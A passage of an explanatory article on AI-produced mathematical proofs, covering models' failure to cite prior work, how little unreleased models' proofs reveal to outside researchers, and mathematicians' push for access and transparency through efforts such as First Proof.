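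Human researchers may also lose credit for their work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says that models often fail to cite the published work they draw on. AGMAI asked companies to search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas in each proof, even if the model found those ideas independently. If companies do this badly, university work will receive fewer citations while contributing as much as before, and the usual measures will overstate how much companies did alone.

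AI researchers get much less from these releases than mathematicians do. The transformer paper described a design that anyone with enough hardware could build and improve. A proof from an unreleased model shows what the model can do but almost nothing about how to build another, though ten summaries of its reasoning may offer some hints. Outsiders cannot rerun the model to see whether it would find the same proof, change its training to learn what mattered, or try it on their own problems.

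OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly, and that it must keep testing internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists. Some mathematicians are trying to get access sooner. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the organisers of First Proof, a test of how well AI can do research-level mathematics, require any company in the second round to provide access and transparency. A company with a strong enough model can decline and publish its proofs on its own website instead.
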